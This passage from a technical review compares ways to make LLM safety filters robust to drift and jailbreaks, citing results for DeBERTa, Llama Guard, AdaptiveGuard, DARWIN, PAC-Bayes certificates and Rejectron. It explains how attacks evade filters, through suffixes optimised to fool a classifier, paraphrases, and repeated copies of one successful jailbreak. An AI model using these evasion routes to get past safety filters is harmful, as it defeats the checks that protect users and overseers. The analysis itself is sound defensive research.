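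A monitor that uses only the filter's own scores can also miss successful attacks, because they make harmful prompts score like benign ones. Leong streamed 22 prompts with suffixes optimised to fool the DeBERTa classifier. Its monitor missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs, even though a length limit had cut the suffix from four of the prompts. The monitor on Llama Guard raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs, because the same suffixes did not fool Llama Guard.

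Comparing the two classifiers on each prompt worked better. In another experiment, flagging prompts on which DeBERTa and Llama Guard disagreed unusually strongly caught 37 of 49 attacks that DeBERTa had scored as safe. But the threshold was the 95th percentile of disagreement on clean prompts, so about one clean prompt in 20 would also be flagged.

Monitors can also compare activations instead of scores. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a 2026 paper, tests whether the activations from a batch of prompts are distributed differently from those of an attack-free reference set. The paper identifies a central difficulty, which is that benign traffic dilutes the attacks in a batch. Its test adapts to find the features that best separate the two samples. On a dataset of jailbreaks against a Llama 3 model, the test detected attacks significantly better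 than standard two-sample tests. The paper also found that the jailbreaks form two groups, one that wraps the request in an elaborate scenario and one that asks directly.

The reference set has to be free of attacks, which is hard to ensure with logs from a live service. If the set contains a jailbreak technique that already gets past the filter, later traffic using that technique will look less unusual.

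### Adapting after an alarm

An alarm shows that something has changed, but the developer still has to repair the filter. Leong tried to repair it without new labels, using conformal prediction. This method gives each prompt a set of possible labels, sized to contain the true label at a target rate, here 90%. After an alarm, the system gave more weight to old labelled examples that resembled the new traffic.

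Those weights came from a simple classifier trained to tell old prompts from new ones by their activations. For three of the four safety classifiers, it separated old and new prompts perfectly. Every old example therefore looked unlike the new traffic and received the same minimum weight, so the reweighting had no effect. On paraphrased harmful prompts, the share of Llama Guard's label sets that contained the true label fell by 71.5 percentage points, and reweighting recovered only 1.5 points.

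Reducing the activations to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights raised coverage on known jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the reweighting failed again for both.

A developer could not rely on even these improvements elsewhere, because the old labelled examples were all benign and the new prompts were all harmful. Benign examples, however they are weighted, cannot show directly how often a classifier errs on harmful ones.

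*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) retrains the filter itself. Like an MPM, it starts from the mean activation of each class and a covariance matrix, although here the classes share the matrix. It measures how many standard deviations a prompt lies from each class mean, allowing for correlations, and treats the prompt as a possible new attack if it is far from both. Because it examines prompts one at a time, it can detect an unusual prompt even among many ordinary ones. But it would miss a harmful prompt whose activations are close to the benign mean.

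In a test with 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, the system caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. Its training data included 17,176 jailbreak prompts from another dataset as examples of unusual input, so some of the test attacks may not have been entirely new.

The system then updated a small set of added parameters after each detected attack. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard under the same procedure, although the harder attacks took up to 38. The system's F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%. Yang and colleagues also updated one model on all ten attacks in turn. After the updates for each attack, the model blocked every held-out example of that attack.

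These updates used only flagged prompts that the researchers knew to be harmful. In deployment, most flagged prompts would be benign. The reported precision implies that the system flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. If 0.1% of traffic consisted of jailbreaks, only about one in 37 flagged prompts would be a jailbreak. Without human review, the system would learn mainly to block unusual but benign prompts.

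## What other robust training methods and certificates assume about future traffic

Any guarantee about future traffic requires something about that traffic to stay the same. The MPM assumes that the mean and covariance of each class don't change. Other methods assume that future prompts stay close to the training prompts, that attacks resemble those a program can write, that all prompts keep coming from one source, or that the rule separating harmful prompts from benign ones stays the same.

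### Reweighting the training prompts

The main alternative to a moment set contains every distribution within some distance, called the radius, of the training data. Kuhn and colleagues note that the developer can shrink the radius as data accumulates, until the set contains only the training distribution. The set of distributions with a fixed mean and covariance, which *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calls the Chebyshev ambiguity set, has no such radius.

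One family of distances, the f-divergences, compares how often each prompt occurs in the two distributions. If P is the training distribution and Q is another, the divergence is

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)\right]$$

where q/p is the factor by which a prompt's frequency changes and f is a convex function that is zero at 1. With f(t) = (t − 1)² and a radius of δ, a group of prompts that makes up a share e of the training data can grow to at most

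$$e+\sqrt{\delta\,e(1-e)}$$

as long as this is below 100%. If δ is 0.5, a prompt that makes up 0.1% of the training data can grow to 2.3%. A prompt that never occurs in training stays at zero, because there is no frequency to multiply. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) lists this as a shortcoming of such sets. For a safety filter it is a serious one, since any wholly new jailbreak is outside the set.

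The same formula gives the worst-case error rate when e is the share of training prompts the filter gets wrong. An error rate of 1% can grow to 8.0%, and 0.05% can grow to 1.6%. The worst case depends only on e and rises with it, so the filter with the lowest training error also has the lowest worst-case error. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove this for f-divergences in general, provided only that the worst-case error is below 100%.

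In practice, developers minimise a smoother loss than the error rate, such as the log loss of logistic regression. Hu and colleagues show that the result largely carries over to such losses. If the developer knows the training distribution exactly and can choose any classifier, robust training with a standard loss has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier. With limited data or a restricted family such as linear filters, the two can differ, but the robust solution also solves ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. The steeper loss makes the filter more sensitive to outliers, such as mislabelled prompts, but does not generally make its error rate more robust.

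In an experiment in *Fast Distributionally Robust Learning with Variance Reduced Min-Max Optimization* (2021), f-divergence training had a clearly lower worst-case log loss than ordinary training. This seems to support the opposite conclusion, but a filter can have a lower worst-case log loss without blocking any more harmful prompts.

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the size of the set, which lets the frequency of every prompt change separately. They propose sorting the training data into groups and letting only the groups' shares change. Suppose harmful prompts come equally from four jailbreak families, and a filter misses 0.5% of the prompts in each of three families and 2.5% in the fourth, or 1% overall. With the same radius of 0.5, the fourth family can grow from 25% to 56% of harmful prompts, which raises the miss rate to 1.6% instead of 8.0%. The filter can then improve its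 worst case by doing better on its weakest family, even if it does somewhat worse on the others.

They tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, letting the class shares change. On the Adult dataset, the worst-case error was 30.4% for both ordinary and f-divergence training and 19.1% for the grouped method. But on data without a shift, the grouped method's error was 18.7%, against 15.3% for ordinary training. The grouped method also reduced the worst-case error in all four tests that used subcategories as groups. A developer could group prompts by topic, month or known attack, but this wouldn't cover a new attack outside those groups.

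### Moving the training prompts

Wasserstein sets allow new prompts. They limit the earth mover's distance from the training data, so an opponent can move each prompt's measurements anywhere as long as the average movement stays within the set's radius.

Even a small average movement in scores can raise the miss rate sharply if the opponent concentrates it on a few prompts. Suppose the scores of harmful prompts in the running example follow a bell curve, with a mean of 20, a threshold of 10 and a miss rate of 1.3%. If every score falls by 1 point, the miss rate rises to 2.2%. An opponent could raise it to about 24% with the same average movement by lowering only the scores nearest the threshold.

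For linear filters, training against such a set turns out to be very familiar. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) shows that it amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the weights, provided the opponent can move prompts but can't change their labels. The radius ε is the strength of the penalty. With the SVM's loss, max{0, 1 − s}, which is never smaller than the error, this gives

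$$\text{error}\ \le\ \text{average training loss}+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$$

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2015) obtains regularised logistic regression in the same way. So a developer who trains a probe with a penalty of this kind already has some Wasserstein robustness, perhaps without knowing it. The match is not exact for the squared penalty that many standard programs use.

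The bound is hard to use at low error rates. The margin is the distance from the boundary at which the loss reaches zero, which is 1/‖w‖. Even if the filter has no training loss, an error bound of 0.05% requires a radius of at most 0.05% of the margin, which almost any drift would exceed.

*Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* also derives guarantees for new data drawn from the same source as the training sample. Like the moment-based guarantees, these may not hold if traffic drifts. Mazuelas and colleagues note that the tightness of Wasserstein bounds depends heavily on choosing the radius well. A radius in activation space is also hard to interpret, because a small change in wording might move the activations a long way.

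### Training against a program that writes attacks

A developer can avoid choosing a distance by using a program to find prompts that fool the filter, then training the filter on them. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a filter that starts from Qwen3Guard, an existing safety model.

For each training prompt, the attack program tries a limited number of times to rewrite it so that the filter misclassifies it but its intent stays the same. The first successful version becomes a training example, or the last attempt if none succeeds. The filter then trains on the rewritten and original prompts with equal weight, the program updates its collection of attack strategies using feedback from the current filter, and the cycle repeats.

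The program also rewrites benign prompts, so that the filter doesn't learn to block every rewritten prompt. Without this step, the share of ordinary questions that the filter let through on one benchmark fell from 98.8% to 81.5%.

Qi and colleagues compared the full method with simpler versions that used the same budget and number of examples. The table shows the average share of harmful prompts caught across nine benchmarks.

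| Training | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard without further training | 84.7% |
| One fixed set of generated attacks | 89.6% |
| New attacks each round, from 100 fixed strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks each round, from 200 fixed strategies | 92.5% |
| Growing set of strategies, no feedback from the filter | 91.7% |
| Full method | 95.0% |

Most of the filter's gain over Qwen3Guard came from training on generated attacks, and training on a fixed set of them produced roughly half of the gain. The filter passed nearly 100% of ordinary benign prompts on average across six sets. It did better than its competitors on benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, but still blocked 20% of them in one benchmark.

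These are measurements, and the method provides no worst-case bound. The training problem has the same minimax form, but its inner maximum covers only prompts that the program can write, and the program finds only some of those in its limited attempts. If a filter caught 1,000 out of 1,000 independent attacks from the program, a developer could conclude with 95% confidence that the filter misses at most 0.3% of that program's attacks, but could not apply that bound to attacks by a person using a different technique.

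Qi and colleagues tested how well the training carries over to unfamiliar attacks by leaving some families of attack out of it. The success rate of these held-out attacks fell from 54% against an early version of the filter to 26% against the last one. With a fixed set of 50 strategies, it fell only to 49%. So the training partly carried over, but about a quarter of unfamiliar attacks still succeeded. Qi and colleagues conclude that defences need to keep evolving.

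### Certificates for filters with short descriptions

PAC-Bayes theory bounds a classifier's error on new data by combining its training error with a measure of its complexity. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) apply it to language models that judge whether a prompt or response is safe. They fine-tune an existing safety model with a small set of added parameters, and measure complexity by the number of bits needed to store those parameters. Few possible filters can be described in a small number of bits, so it is unlikely that one of them does well on the training data by luck.

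Let ê be the error rate on n labelled examples, e the true error rate, and L the length of the description in bits. With 95% confidence,

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat e\,\|\,e)\ \le\ \frac{L\ln 2+\ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{0.05}}{n}$$

where kl(ê‖e) = ê ln(ê/e) + (1 − ê) ln((1 − ê)/(1 − e)) measures how far apart the two rates are. The certificate is the largest e that satisfies the inequality.

On the largest dataset, LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, needs between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to store its changes to a model, which gives a bound of 100%. Lamb and colleagues developed a version that can store its changes to a model with 8 billion parameters in about 80 bits. Encoding the length takes a few more bits, so L is about 90. If such a filter made no errors, the certificate would be about 8.4% with 792 examples and about 0.02% with 300,567.

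The real filters make many more errors than that. For each dataset, the table gives the best certificate among five models and compares that model's test error with its LoRA version's.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Certified bound | Test error | Test error with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0% | 15.8% | 9.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8% | 15.8% | 11.6% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8% | 15.1% | 11.2% |
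| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9% | 16.2% | 14.1% |

On BeaverTails the bound is less than a percentage point above the test error, much tighter than any MPM bound in this range. More data would hardly lower the bound, because the filter's own error rate now makes up nearly all of it. The compact filters also have higher test errors than the LoRA versions, so a developer who wants a certificate has to accept a less accurate filter.

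A simple test can give a tighter guarantee than the certificate. On Egida, the error was 15.8% on 196 test examples, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 25%, well below the certified 36.0%. Lamb and colleagues argue that test-based bounds use up labelled examples that could have gone into training, and don't show why some ways of fine-tuning generalise better than others.

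The certificate assumes that labelled examples and future traffic come independently from the same distribution. That distribution can include jailbreaks, as Egida does, but it can't change. A new language model, system prompt or mix of users requires a new calculation on fresh labelled data. Like an MRC's bound, the certificate limits only the overall error rate, so it has the same weakness when harmful prompts are rare.

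### Declining to decide

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee that holds for any test prompts, including prompts from an opponent who knows the trained filter. The filter must be allowed to decline to classify some prompts, and it must see the whole batch of unlabelled test prompts before deciding which ones.

The Rejectron algorithm starts with a filter that makes no errors on the training data. It then searches the same family of classifiers for one that agrees with the filter on every training prompt but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test batch. If it finds one, it declines to classify any test prompt on which the two disagree. It repeats the search on the remaining prompts until it finds no more such classifiers.

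Few errors remain when the algorithm stops, provided the family contains the rule that correctly separates harmful from benign prompts. That rule agrees with the filter on all the training data. If the filter misclassified more than a fraction ε of the batch, counting only errors on prompts it accepts, the correct rule would be a rival and the algorithm would not have stopped.

This handles the copying that breaks the MPM's certificate. If copies of one successful jailbreak make up more than ε of the batch, the algorithm has to decline them. No method that fixes its rule for declining in advance can guarantee this, because an attacker can find one mistake the rule accepts and repeat it.

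Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated the difference by training on handwritten lowercase letters and testing on two sets. One included uppercase letters, and the other included thousands of near-copies of letters that a classifier had misclassified. SelectiveNet, a leading method whose rule for declining to classify is fixed during training, had a reported error rate of 0.8% on the first set and 76.8% on the second. A basic version of the researchers' approach, which declines letters that look more like test data than training data, kept errors low on both sets while declining few ordinary letters.

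A live safety filter would struggle to meet the requirements. The guaranteed error limit for n training prompts and n test prompts, with confidence 1 − η, is

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}}+\frac{\log_2(1/\eta)}{n}$$

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. For linear filters, d is one more than the number of measurements. With two measurements, a limit of 1% requires about 1.3 million labelled prompts and a batch of the same size, more than a day's traffic for a service with a million prompts a day. With 4,096 activation coordinates, it requires about 2.6 billion of each. A better algorithm couldn't avoid this growth, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in the worst case any method needs numbers of both kinds that grow in proportion to d/ε².

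The limit also counts errors as a share of the whole batch, so it too means little when harmful prompts are rare.

Users expect an answer within seconds, so the filter can't wait for the batch to fill. An operator could use yesterday's traffic to decide which prompts to decline today. Goldwasser and colleagues have a version of the theorem for new prompts, but it assumes they come from the same distribution as the unlabelled batch, and users could change their prompts after the operator had set the rule. They suggest a more practical use: running the method daily on past traffic and flagging the declined items for inspection. That could expose a new jailbreak soon after it spreads, though only after the model had answered some of the prompts.

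The correct rule also has to stay the same and belong to the family. If the best classifier in the family errs on 1% of prompts, no method can guarantee that the error rate on new traffic and the share of ordinary prompts declined will both be below about 3.5%. For a guarantee of 0.05% on both, the best classifier could err on at most about 0.0002% of prompts. If new traffic looks nothing like the training data, the filter may decline all of it, and a slower model or a human reviewer would have to handle every prompt.

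### The methods compared

The table lists what each method needs to stay the same and what it provides in return.

| Method | What has to stay the same | What the developer gets | Main drawback for a safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPM | Mean and covariance of each class | A bound on each class's error | A 0.05% bound needs a separation of about 45 standard deviations |
| MRC | Averages of chosen features, within tolerances | A bound on overall error | A low bound can hide a filter that misses every harmful prompt |
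| f-divergence training | The prompts that can occur; their frequencies can change within a radius | A bound on average loss or error | No cover for new prompts, and often the same filter as ordinary training |
| f-divergence training with groups | The mix of prompts within each group | A bound that allows for changes in the groups' shares | The developer has to anticipate the groups |
| Wasserstein training | Closeness to the training data, on average | A bound on average loss, and so on error | Low error bounds allow almost no movement |
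| DARWIN | The kinds of attack the program can write | A measured catch rate, with no bound | About a quarter of attacks from held-out families succeeded |
| PAC-Bayes certificate | The source of prompts and responses | A bound on overall error, with 95% confidence | Any shift requires new labelled data |
| Rejectron | The correct rule, which must belong to the filter's family | Few errors among accepted prompts, whatever the traffic | The filter has to see a huge batch before it decides |
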